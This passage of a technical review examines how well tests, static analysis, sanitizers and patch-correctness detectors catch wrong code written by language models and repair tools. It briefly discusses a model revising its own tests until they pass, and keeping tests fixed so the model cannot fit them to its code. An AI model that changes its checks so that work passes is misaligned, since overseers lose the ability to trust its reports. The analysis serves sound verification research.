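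Liu, Yang and colleagues use the term "interpretive lock-in" for a mistaken or missing requirement that persists in the plan, the program and the tests through revision. A passing test shows only that the program matches their shared interpretation, which may differ from the request. If a model interprets the customer request as being about single orders, its plan will mention orders above 100, its code will compare each order with 100, and its tests will check for that behaviour. More rounds of testing will make the plan, code and tests more consistent with each other without correcting the misinterpretation.

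Lock-in requires the same mistake to survive a revision that could have corrected it, so a false pass alone doesn't establish it. In one task, PlanAudit repaired the sample data for joining two tables but kept the wrong price formula. The sample values were so small that the right and wrong formulas gave the same relative ratios, and the program passed all 13 tests. A different revision changed how the program joined two tables, which introduced a fault and reduced the share of obligations the code met from 50% to 40%. All 21 tests passed, but this wasn't lock-in because the fault was new.

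Extracting obligations from the description didn't protect against shared mistakes, although it should have. The researchers examined 52 obligations that programs violated after PlanAudit despite passing their tests. No test covered 24 of these obligations, although the plan had mentioned 17 of those. The other 28 each had a relevant test that was too weak: 13 tests checked only part of the requirement, 11 treated the program's own output format as correct, three used data that couldn't distinguish correct behavior from incorrect behavior, and one repeated the program's faulty logic.

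So a tester who only counts the obligations that have tests would miss more than half of these violations. Each test also needs an input on which a plausible wrong program gives a different result. For the customer function, a test labeled "total spending" would pass an audit even if every customer in it had only one order.

The study can't show whether PlanAudit made correct programs more likely, because no procedure produced any matches. The audit also came with up to eight model calls instead of three and permission to rewrite the tests, so a suite could pass because the program had improved or because the tests had changed. With the audit, code scores rose on only three of the 30 tasks. In one of those the reference was doubtful, and in another the output changed between runs.

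The researchers wrote new programs for ten tasks. Again, none of the 30 runs matched the reference, and all 25 that passed their tests were false passes. This suggests that the failures weren't due to chance in a single attempt. But the rate can't be used to estimate how often other code would fail, because the researchers chose the ten tasks after seeing the main results. They also tested only one model, so the results don't show how others would do.

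Liu, Yang and colleagues recommend deriving tests from the request before anyone looks at the program, and keeping the tests fixed during revision. This would stop the model from adjusting the tests to suit its code, but they acknowledge that the model could still misread the request in the same way when writing both.

### One score for many programs

*Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents DS3, a method for choosing one program from a large set that a model has written for the same request. DS3 scores the candidates together, without a list of obligations or any expected outputs.

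DS3 begins with static cleaning. It parses each answer, keeps the longest valid block of code and removes any functions that the requested function doesn't use. It also parses the model's tests, but keeps the inputs and discards the expected outputs, because only 33.3% to 48.9% of the tests were semantically correct, depending on which of five models wrote them. DS3 then checks the inputs against the function's declared parameters and removes duplicates. Compared with CodeT, an earlier selection method, these steps reduced the number of runs by roughly 42% to 61%.

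Next, each program gets a static score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of the program's Pylint rating and cyclomatic complexity, with simpler code scoring higher. The scores form a vector **s**.

DS3 then runs every program on every input and compares their outputs. The similarity of programs *i* and *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = (inputs on which both run successfully and give the same output) / (all inputs).

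These similarities form a matrix *P*, and each program has a similarity of 1 with itself. The final scores are

**s\*** = *P***s**.

Program *i* scores *s*\*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ, which is the sum of all the programs' static scores, including its own, each weighted by how often program *i* agrees with that program.

Suppose there are three candidates with static scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. The first two always agree, and the third agrees with each of them on half the inputs. The matrix is

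```text
1.0   1.0   0.5
1.0   1.0   0.5
0.5   0.5   1.0
```

and the final scores are

- *s*\*₁ = 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0
- *s*\*₂ = 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0
- *s*\*₃ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.75

The first two tie although their static scores are far apart, and the third loses although its static score is perfect.

Any two programs that run successfully and agree on every input will tie in this way. Any other program that matches one of them on an input also matches the other, so their rows in *P* are identical, and so are their final scores. This conflicts with the claim by Liu, Xue and colleagues that static scores capture differences that running the code misses. If the chosen inputs don't reveal a difference between two programs, the static scores can't affect which of them ranks higher. In the customer example, a program that sorts the input in place and one that sorts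 a copy return the same names, so DS3 would score them equally even if a static tool had flagged the first.

What the static scores can change is the weight of a whole group. Suppose the candidates form two groups, with identical behavior inside each group and a similarity of *p* between them. Let *S* and *T* be the sums of the groups' static scores. A program in the first group scores *S* + *pT* and one in the second scores *pS* + *T*, so the difference is

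(*S* + *pT*) − (*pS* + *T*) = (1 − *p*)(*S* − *T*).

If the groups differ on some input, DS3 picks the group with the larger sum, so it acts as a majority vote that gives tidier programs more weight.

A wrong majority can easily win such a vote. Suppose 120 of 200 programs wrongly compare each customer order with 100 and have an average static score of 0.8. Their scores add up to 96, while the 80 programs that correctly calculate totals would reach only 80 even with perfect scores. If the split were 110 to 90, better static scores could let the correct group win. But style and complexity predicted correctness poorly in Huang and colleagues' study, so they might equally well make the wrong group win a close vote.

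Given 200 GPT-3.5 Turbo programs per problem, DS3 chose a correct one for 81.71% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 78.05% for CodeT and GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual success rate of 68.38%. On MBPP, DS3 reached 76.11%, compared with 71.90% for CodeT.

Removing parts of the method in an ablation showed that most of the gain came from agreement between programs. Giving every program the same static score lowered the HumanEval result from 81.71% to 79.88%, a difference of three problems out of 164. This is about what one would expect if static scores matter only in close votes.

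Removing the dynamic part lowered the result to 68.29%, but this is weak evidence about how well static scores work alone. The researchers removed it by setting every similarity to 1, which gives every program the sum of all the static scores. The programs therefore all tie and the choice among them is arbitrary, so, as expected, the result is almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual rate. A fair test of static ranking would set the similarities between different programs to 0, leaving each program with its own static score. The ablation doesn't include that test, so it doesn't support the claim that the two parts work better together than separately.

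The same explanation fits the results when DS3 was allowed five programs per problem instead of one. Its success rate rose only to 82.93%, slightly below the 83.15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo without ranking. The five highest-ranked programs probably often came from the same group, so if one was wrong, the others were too.

On HumanEval+, the version with EvalPlus's additional tests, DS3's success rate fell to 73.17%, or 120 problems instead of 134. If DS3 chose the same programs both times, about 14 of its original successes were false passes by the stricter standard. CodeT fell by a similar amount, to 67.87%.

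GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model, and current models leave less room for such improvements on short problems. With four other models, none of them recent, DS3 beat the best rival by 1.1 to 8.2 percentage points on HumanEval problems that had at least one correct candidate. With StarCoder, which isn't recent either, it only tied with the best rival.

The method also assumes that all correct programs behave identically. If some programs for the customer request count refunds and others ignore them, DS3 will favor the larger group without telling the user that there was a choice.

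### Rejecting on one warning or two

A system that keeps its static and dynamic verdicts separate needs a rule for when to reject a program. It can reject the program if either check flags it, as in Invalidator, a tool for judging automated bug fixes. Or it can reject the program only if both checks flag it, which is in effect what happens when a static warning counts only if running the program confirms it.

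Suppose that a static check flags 60% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones, while a dynamic check flags 50% of wrong programs and 2% of correct ones. Suppose also that the checks are independent among wrong programs and among correct ones, so a flag from one check doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other.

Both checks miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of wrong programs, so at least one flags the other 80%. At least one also flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 21.6% of correct programs. Requiring both checks to flag a program lowers these rates to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of wrong programs and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% of correct ones.

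The effect of these rates depends on how common wrong programs are. The table applies them to 1,000 programs that passed their tests, of which 110 are wrong, in line with Wang and colleagues' estimate for SWE-bench Verified.

| Rule | Wrong programs flagged (of 110) | Correct programs flagged (of 890) |
|---|---|---|
| Static check alone | 66 | 178 |
| Dynamic check alone | 55 | 18 |
| Either check | 88 | 192 |
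| Both checks | 33 | 4 |

The "either" rule catches 33 more wrong programs than the dynamic check alone, but a reviewer has to look at 174 more correct ones. Under the "both" rule, about nine in ten flagged programs are wrong, but 77 wrong programs get through. A team could reject programs automatically when both checks flag them and send those with a single flag to a reviewer. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

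These figures rely on independence, and a shared misreading breaks it. Suppose that 30% of the wrong programs contain a misreading that both checks share, so neither check can detect them. To keep their overall detection rates of 60% and 50%, the checks must catch 0.6/0.7 ≈ 86% and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 71% of the remaining wrong programs. If they are independent on those, the proportion of all wrong programs that both detect is

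0.7 × (0.6/0.7) × (0.5/0.7) ≈ 43%.

At least one check detects 60% + 50% − 43% = 67%, instead of 80%. Each check performs as well as before when measured alone, so separate evaluations would not reveal the loss. In the extreme case, the dynamic check detects only programs that the static check also detects, and the "either" rule detects 60%, the same as the static check alone.

Shared misreadings can also cause both checks to reject the same correct code. If a model wrongly infers that refunds must count, it may write a test for them and also flag their absence when it reads the program. In the worst case, the static check flags every correct program that the dynamic check flags, and the "both" rule rejects 2% of correct programs instead of 0.4%. Two warnings from the same model are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, especially if the model also wrote the obligations.

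Published detection rates can't simply replace the invented ones, because different detectors look for different faults. Several look for "hallucinations" in code. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) detects them by running the code, and includes a benchmark of 8,883 samples from 699 tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) uses the syntax tree instead. On 200 short pieces of code, its tool found 87.6% of the hallucinations with no false alarms and corrected 77.0% of those it identified. *Advancing LLM-Generated Code Reliability* (Yang, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*) proposes a hybrid approach to detecting hallucinations.

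The tool by Khati and colleagues looks for code that conflicts with known facts, such as a call to a library function that doesn't exist. The customer function contains no such call, so even a perfect detector of this kind would accept it. A tool can therefore have a high detection rate for hallucinations and still miss every misread requirement.

Rewording the request is a more direct way to keep programs from sharing a misreading. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) describes a method that paraphrases the request, has a model write a program from each version and compares the programs. On HumanEval, it detected 75% of GPT-4's wrong programs and falsely flagged 8.6% of the correct ones. A model might ignore "in total" but follow "across all their orders", and the difference between the resulting programs would expose the error. The similarity of the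 paraphrases had an important effect on both missed errors and false alarms. A faithful paraphrase can't supply a missing rule for refunds, but if the programs handled refunds differently, the developer would have a reason to add one.

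## What has research on automated bug fixes shown about combining the two?

Researchers in automated program repair, which builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer, encountered incorrect patches that passed their tests years before language models wrote much code. Early tools such as GenProg kept changing a faulty program until it passed the available tests. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) cites a manual check that found 98% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong.

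Some patches passed their tests by removing functionality. In one case, a bug in a mathematics library made an optimization method loop forever. A repair tool called Kali inserted `if (true) return`, so the method always stopped after one iteration. The failing test then passed, but the algorithm usually needs many iterations to reach an answer. The developers' fix stopped the loop only once the results had settled.

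Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every available test, and correct if it repairs the fault without breaking anything else. They usually judge correctness by comparing the patch with the developers' fix. A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch, the repair field's version of a false pass. Patch correctness assessment is the task of telling correct patches from overfitting ones.

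### Methods that used one kind of evidence

PATCH-SIM, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2018, compares how a program runs before and after a patch. It assumes that a correct patch changes little about runs that already passed and more about runs that failed. The tool generates extra test inputs and sorts them into likely passes and likely failures by how closely their runs resemble those of existing tests, so it doesn't need the correct outputs for the new inputs.

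Wu and colleagues report that PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and kept all 29 correct ones. But it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers, because a correct patch sometimes has to change how a program runs.

If the developers' fix is available, it can supply the correct outputs for tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) generated tests from the fixed program and ran them on each patch. The tests exposed 72% of the overfitting patches (274 of 381), and generating the tests took more than 87% of the running time. This method is useful for grading repair tools, but developers can't use it on a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

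ODS (Ye and colleagues, 2022) extracts features from the syntax trees of the buggy and patched code, without running the program. A classifier learns from past patches which features tend to go with overfitting. On the 139 patches that Le-Cong and colleagues used to compare methods, ODS caught 70 of 109 overfitting patches and wrongly rejected 5 of 30 correct ones. The tests generated from the developers' fix caught and wrongly rejected the same numbers of patches.

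### How Invalidator combines them

Invalidator, the tool by Le-Cong and colleagues, compares three programs: the buggy original, the patched version and the developers' fix. Its dynamic part uses Daikon, which records the values of variables when a method starts and finishes. Daikon checks these values against 311 templates, such as "*x* is at least *y*" or "these two lists have the same length". A statement that fits the recorded runs is called a "likely" invariant because an untried input might break it.

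Let *B* be the buggy program and *G* the developers' fix. Let Pass(*X*) be the invariants that Daikon infers for program *X* from the tests that already passed before the repair, and Fail(*X*) those it infers from the tests that exposed the bug. Invalidator approximates correct behavior by *C* and faulty behavior by *E*:

*C* = Pass(*B*) ∩ Pass(*G*)

*E* = Fail(*B*) \ Fail(*G*)

*C* contains the invariants that the buggy and fixed programs share on the passing tests, and *E* contains the invariants that hold only for the buggy program on the failing tests. Invalidator rejects a patched program *P* if an invariant in *C* is missing from Pass(*P*) or an invariant in *E* appears in Fail(*P*).

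In the looping method, for example, Daikon infers for both the buggy and fixed versions that the iteration count is higher after a call than before. For Kali's version, it infers that the count rises by exactly one. Invalidator rejects the patch because Daikon didn't infer the original invariant for it, even though a count that rises by one still satisfies that invariant. The rejection is correct here, but Invalidator could reject a correct patch in the same way if the test runs happened to be unusually uniform.

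If the invariants reveal no problem, Invalidator moves on to its static part. CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, turns each of the three programs into a list of 768 numbers. Invalidator measures how much the patched program's numbers differ from those of the other two, and a classifier estimates the probability that the patch is overfitting. This part rejects the patch only if the probability is above 0.975, a threshold the researchers set high to avoid rejecting correct patches. Invalidator therefore rejects a patch if either part flags it.

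The researchers collected 885 patches from Defects4J, but they used most of them for training and tuning. The results come from the 139 that they held back:

| Version | Overfitting patches caught (of 109) | Correct patches rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants only | 56 | 2 |
| Learned comparison only | 74 | 3 |
| Both | 86 | 3 |

The full tool's accuracy was 81%, but rejecting every patch would have scored 78%. The counts in the table are better evidence. Adding the invariants to the learned comparison caught 12 more overfitting patches without rejecting any more correct ones. If the two parts' misses had been statistically independent, together they would have caught about 92 overfitting patches, so combining them helped, but less than their separate results suggest. The rate of false rejections is uncertain because there were only 30 correct patches.

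Much of the static part's success depends on the developers' fix. Without it, the CodeBERT comparison caught 36 overfitting patches instead of 74.

Invalidator is also slow. Le-Cong and colleagues gave Daikon up to five hours per patch to infer the dynamic features, and Invalidator used only the static part if Daikon didn't finish in time. Assessing the 139 patches then took another 15.5 hours, or about seven minutes each. *PatchZero* (2023) gives the five-hour limit as the time the inference took.

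### An independent test

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested Invalidator and five other detectors under more realistic conditions. Earlier datasets often combined patches from different experiments and added developers' fixes to increase the number of correct patches. Williams and colleagues instead used two datasets that kept the proportions of correct and incorrect patches that repair tools had produced. One dataset came from ten older tools and the other from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned to fix bugs.

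Invalidator did much worse than in its original evaluation:

| Test | Patches | Overfitting patches caught | Correct patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 139 | 79% | 90% |
| Independent test, older tools | 798 | 35% | 92% |
| Independent test, RepairLLaMA | 169 | 12% | 89% |

Invalidator still kept about nine in ten correct patches, but it accepted nearly all of the language model's overfitting ones. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers ran it. They say they excluded detectors that need the developers' fix, but Invalidator needs that fix according to its own description, so it is unclear what they gave it to compare the patches against.

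LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model as the classifier, had the opposite weakness. It caught 77% of RepairLLaMA's overfitting patches but kept only 37% of the correct ones. Williams and colleagues suggest combining dynamic and learned detectors to get the strengths of both, but didn't test this.

They also asked whether a detector saves a developer any work compared with reading patches in random order. If *K* of *N* patches are correct, the probability that *n* randomly chosen patches include at least one correct patch is

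1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two correct patches among ten, a developer has to read eight to have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

By this standard, random reading did at least as well as each detector on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs for which the older tools had produced a correct patch (82% for Invalidator). The comparison is somewhat harsh on the detectors, because ties count in favor of random reading and no detector could have done better than random reading on the 16 bugs that had only correct patches. But the detectors also saved little reading in absolute terms. On RepairLLaMA's patches, a developer using Invalidator would read an average of 2.90 patches per bug, compared with 2.93 with random reading, and Invalidator took more than five minutes to assess each patch.

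Catching more bad patches doesn't necessarily lead to more correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a detector that looks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but building it into a repair tool produced only one more correct fix.

### Do newer methods still run the code?

Some recent methods use no runtime evidence. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier that reads only the buggy and patched code. It first rewrites many pieces of code without changing their behavior, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. To make the classifier respond to changes in meaning rather than wording, it then trains a language model called BERT to represent each piece and its rewritten version by similar numbers, and unrelated pieces by different ones. Finally, it trains the model on labeled patches.

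ComPass reached 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 patches, but the dataset makes this hard to interpret. Developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, while repair tools generated all 1,105 overfitting ones. A rule that accepted every developer patch and rejected every tool patch would score 91% without assessing correctness. ComPass isn't given a patch's author, but it could have learned to recognize the style of machine-made edits. None of the tools in the dataset was a large language model, so the result also doesn't show how accurate ComPass would be on patches written by LLMs.

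When Zhang and colleagues tested ComPass on projects whose labeled patches it had not seen, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 81%. Even these figures may be too high, because the unlabeled code used for training came from the same collection of projects.

ComPass did far better than GPT-3.5, which scored 62%, but GPT-3.5 is a very old model and its prompt was confusing. The model had to fill in a field named `is_overfitting` with 0 if the patch was overfitting and 1 if it was a genuine fix.

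Other recent work does use runtime evidence, though not always to judge finished patches. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) presents TraceRepair, in which language-model agents use records of the program's execution while they write and debate possible fixes. PatchDiff compares finished patches with the developers' version by running both.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares running the code, reading it, and combining the two. It studies fixes for security flaws that make a program crash, and uses the buggy original as the reference. A patch should stop the crash but behave like the original on inputs that never caused one. One bad patch in the dataset passed the project's tests even though it prevented the crash by rejecting every valid name.

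In the static method, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both versions and describes an input that would make them behave differently, the path each would take through the code, and the visible effect. In the hybrid method, another agent turns this description into an actual input. The system then runs both versions on that input and compares the values they write in the affected function.

| Method | Bad patches caught (of 251) | Good patches flagged (of 134) |
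|---|---|---|
| Running on altered versions of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Running on inputs that a model wrote from the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Hybrid | 64% | 18% |
| Hybrid, only with evidence of a visible effect | 62% | 13% |
| Reading only, with evidence of a visible effect | 79% | 19% |

The static findings greatly improved the choice of inputs, but reading alone still caught the most bad patches. The fairest comparison is between the methods in the last two rows, which require the same kind of evidence. Confirming the model's findings by running the code reduced false alarms by 6 percentage points but also reduced detection by 17 points. An unconfirmed finding may still be correct, because the agent may have built the wrong input or the difference may have appeared outside the one function that the system recorded.

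Running the code also couldn't remove false alarms about real but intended differences in behavior. In one program, an error code of 0 led to a crash. The developers' fix also changed how the program handled negative codes, which had never caused a crash. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations in how they compared the runs.

The advantage of reading might not hold for patches written by language models. The bad patches in this study were developers' fixes with small planted errors, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit. These errors may be easier to notice by reading than a plausible fix based on a wrong idea.

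### How reliable are the labels?

All these detection rates depend on the patches being labeled correctly, and reviewers often disagree about the labels. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

Running the code can expose some labeling mistakes. The tests generated in 2019 from developers' fixes also rejected 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, as the earlier researchers confirmed. The other six rejections were false alarms caused by invalid inputs or peculiarities of the developers' code. ComPass takes its labels from earlier datasets, so it may have inherited similar mistakes.

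Stored test results can be wrong too. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) describes a way to check them without running any code. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and if such a copy is recorded as failing, the fault must lie in the testing setup. On bugs where GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had both reproduced the fix, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the models by these records would therefore underrate GPT-4.

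Many patches that passed the tests have no label because nobody reviewed them. To compare two methods of choosing patches, Nafis calculates the smallest and largest possible difference in their success rates across all possible values of the missing labels. For one pair, the difference could be anywhere from −4.41 to +9.84 percentage points, so the known labels don't show which method is better.

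More testing doesn't always help, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. If two methods would tie if every unlabeled patch were wrong, more tests cannot separate them. Nafis used 34.7 hours of computing time on tests that could not settle one such comparison. Rerunning the developers' fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some recorded failures were errors.

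### What carries over to newly written code?

A repair tool starts with a buggy program, which shows much of the behavior to keep, and usually a failing test, which shows something to change. In research, the developers' fix is often available too. A model that writes a function from a request has none of these.

Likely invariants can be misleading when the tests are too narrow. The only test of the original customer function used a list that was already in order. A tool like Daikon would record the same list before and after the call, and could wrongly infer that the function leaves its input unchanged. More varied tests would prevent this mistake, but the invariants would still describe what the function does rather than what the user wanted.

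Comparison is more useful when an earlier version exists. Running the original and repaired customer functions on the refund example would show that the repair changed how refunds count. But it would also show a difference for Ana's two orders of 60, where the repair was meant to change the result. In DeepDiff, a crash shows which inputs the original handled badly. The customer function doesn't crash on either input, so someone has to decide which difference is wanted.

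In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers gave a repair tool additional tests generated from the buggy program. The tool's patches then broke less existing behavior in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But where the original patch had only partly fixed the bug, the tests improved the result in two cases and made it worse in two, because tests based on a buggy program can require the program to keep the bug. Similarly, when an AI agent works on an existing project, the old code can help show whether the agent has broken something, but it is little help in judging whether a new feature does what the user asked.

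Classifiers like ComPass can judge a patch without the developer's fix, but they need the buggy version for comparison and may not work on unfamiliar code. Wu and colleagues report that when researchers tried nine existing detectors on 1,988 patches from a single repair tool, both learned classifiers and similarity-based methods did worse than before. According to Zhang and colleagues, PATCH-SIM also did worse on a larger dataset, where it caught only 38.9% of the overfitting patches, compared with 57% in its original one. Complete new programs differ from small edits much more than one set of patches differs from another, so a classifier for new programs would need its own labeled examples and a test on projects it had not seen.

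## Do static and dynamic checks flag the same programs?

The best evidence on this question comes from research on safety and security. A tool needs the user's request to determine that a function should add up totals, but it can flag a read past the end of an array without the request, because almost no user wants that. Researchers can therefore run several automatic checks for such errors on thousands of programs and compare the results.

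Developers rarely write such requirements down, but these requirements are still part of the intent. Suppose a model wrote the repaired customer function in C++ and stored each total in cents as a 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a customer spent more than about 21.5 million, the total would overflow and typically become negative, so the function would leave that customer out. A safety tool could detect the overflow, but it wouldn't flag the original mistake of comparing each order with 100, because that comparison is safe.

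### Sanitizers and bounded model checking

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds around risky operations in a program, so that the program reports an error if one of them goes wrong during a run. AddressSanitizer looks for memory errors, such as reading outside an array or using memory the program has already released. Its guide, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* describes a companion tool for operations whose result the language leaves undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer. Like other dynamic methods, both tools should give very few false alarms but can report only faults that a test input triggers.

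Bounded model checking searches for an input that causes an error, so nobody has to supply one. The checker first replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. With a limit of five, the loop becomes five nested copies, each of which runs only if the loop's condition still holds, as the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains. The checker can then translate the program into a logical formula, and a solver looks for input values that would cause an error, called a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, that error cannot occur within the limit.

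The checker would miss a fault that needs a sixth pass through the loop. CBMC, a checker of this kind, can optionally test whether the limit was high enough, according to the CProver manual.

### Four kinds of check on the same C++ programs

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, used both static and dynamic checks on VulBench-CPP, their collection of 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, with up to three attempts each per task. The other 1,695 are human solutions that the contests accepted, at most two per task.

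The researchers ran the tasks' public tests twice, the second time with both sanitizers on. They also checked the code with two static tools, cppcheck and clang-tidy, and with the bounded model checker ESBMC, which they limited to ten passes per loop and 60 seconds per program. The tests and sanitizers covered only 4,962 programs, because the rest didn't compile or belonged to tasks without public tests.

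The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. These figures understate both rates because they include programs that had no tests to run and so could not trigger a sanitizer. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%. Integer overflow was about eight times as common in AI code, and access beyond a block of allocated memory was about ten times as common, but reading outside an array's bounds was more common in human code.

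Each AI model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three sets of attempts. On a sample of tasks, the rate fell from 16.8% to 12.9% when the models were first shown two clean human solutions, but this difference could be due to chance.

To make the comparison fairer, Mahmud and colleagues estimated odds ratios with a regression that took account of which programs solved the same task. If a check flags a proportion *p* of programs, the odds of a flag are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds ratio is

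OR = [*p*(AI) / (1 − *p*(AI))] / [*p*(human) / (1 − *p*(human))],

so a value above 1 means that the check flags AI code more often.

| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.03) |
| Cppcheck | 38.3% | 45.1% | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.81) |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) |

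The sanitizer ratio is adjusted for the share of tests each program passed. Without that adjustment it would be about 4, so much of the raw gap seems to reflect the AI programs' lower pass rate. The cppcheck ratio is adjusted for program length, which predicted cppcheck's warnings better than authorship did.

Mahmud and colleagues say that AI and human code look equally safe under static analysis. That roughly matches cppcheck's unadjusted rates, but clang-tidy flagged 59.2% of human programs and only about 30% of AI programs. Most of cppcheck's findings also concerned code quality, which doesn't reliably indicate correctness. The static tools therefore largely measured something other than safety, and their results are weak evidence about whether the code is safe.

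### Why so few programs appear on both lists

Among the 4,962 programs that ran tests, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of programs on both lists by the number on at least one:

120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) ≈ 0.07.

A value of 1 would mean the lists were identical. Two unrelated checks with the same totals would share about 169 programs by chance (657 × 1,280 / 4,962), which is more than these two actually share.

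This is partly because ESBMC often reached no verdict. It reached one on 2,162 of these programs, including 219 that the sanitizers had flagged. It flagged 55% of those 219 and 60% of the others. So even when ESBMC reached a verdict, its warnings were almost no help in predicting whether a program would trigger a sanitizer.

Mahmud and colleagues give an example of each method flagging a program that the other doesn't. The two examples are very different, so they may not show that each method finds real faults that the other misses.

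The fault that the tests missed is in Gemma's program for a task called "Bear and Raspberry". The program reads a number `n`, then a list of `n` numbers, and later calculates `n - 1`. No test triggered a sanitizer, and neither static tool reported a fault. ESBMC found that the subtraction overflows if `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer. But a list can't have a negative length, so the task would never supply that input. If it did, standard C++ would stop with an error when the program tried to create a list of length `n`, before it reached the subtraction. ESBMC uses its own models of the standard library, which may be why it reported the overflow anyway.

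The fault ESBMC missed is much more serious. In "Divisor Subtraction", Gemma's program repeatedly subtracts the smallest divisor above 1 from a number and counts the steps until it reaches 0. For an even number the divisor is always 2, so an even number above about 4.3 billion needs more steps than a 32-bit counter can hold. The counter is the program's answer, so the overflow also makes the program functionally wrong. The sanitizer reported the overflow on three of the eight tests. ESBMC reported success because it followed the loop for only ten passes and the researchers had switched off the option that warns about unfinished loops.

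The same two problems affect the totals. ESBMC did not flag 537 of the programs that triggered a sanitizer, but it ran out of time on 290 of them, couldn't parse 145 and stopped with an error on 3. It finished checking only the other 99 and found no problems within its limit. ESBMC therefore reached no result for most of the 537, so the two methods did not disagree on those programs.

ESBMC also flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not. Some may contain real faults that the public tests were too weak to trigger. But ESBMC allowed every input to take any value, and 1,261 of its 2,058 warnings across the whole collection were about arithmetic overflow, which extreme inputs easily cause. Running a program on ESBMC's counterexample could confirm the overflow, but confirming that the task allows the input would require adding each task's input limits to the ESBMC check. Without those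 limits, a team that rejected every program flagged by ESBMC or the sanitizers would reject 1,817 of the 4,962 without knowing how many had a fault that mattered.

Coverage also differed between human and AI code. At first, ESBMC couldn't parse 89.9% of the human programs, compared with 22.7% of Gemma's. The main cause was a header file, popular with contest programmers, that conflicts with ESBMC's own library. After the researchers replaced it and made two other small edits, ESBMC reached a verdict on 58.9% of human programs but only 33.3% of Gemma's. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on more than 500 programs, because a check can time out when the computer is busy. The odds ratio of 0.75 may therefore reflect which programs ESBMC could handle more than which were safer, and the researchers treat it only as a description of their data.

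### Programs that had passed every test

Sanitizers flagged AI code more often than human code overall, but less often among programs that passed all their tests. Of those programs, sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 written by AI (1.8%) and 27 of 748 written by humans (3.6%). A developer relying on tests would have accepted all of these flagged programs.

This is probably a selection effect. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. The AI programs that passed were probably mostly for easier tasks, which need simpler code with fewer chances to go wrong, while the human programs included many more solutions to hard tasks.

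An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose 1% of passing programs for easy tasks and 6% of those for hard tasks trigger a sanitizer, whether a model or a person wrote them. If 80% of the passing AI programs are for easy tasks, their overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If the passing human programs are split evenly between easy and hard tasks, their rate is 3.5%. Human code would look worse even though it was equally safe at each difficulty level. Comparing only tasks that both a model and a person had solved would test this explanation, although 14 and 27 cases might be too few.

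By the same counts, the sanitizers added little to the tests for these models. They flagged 614 AI programs, but 600 of those had already failed at least one test. A sanitizer could help explain those failures, but the developer would already have known something was wrong. The other 14 were the only false passes the sanitizers exposed. A stronger model would fail fewer tests, so sanitizers might account for a larger share of the errors found in its code.

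The test results aren't entirely reliable either. A quarter of the human programs failed a test even though the contests had accepted them, so the researchers' tests probably rejected some correct programs. This could happen if a task has several valid answers and the test accepts only one.

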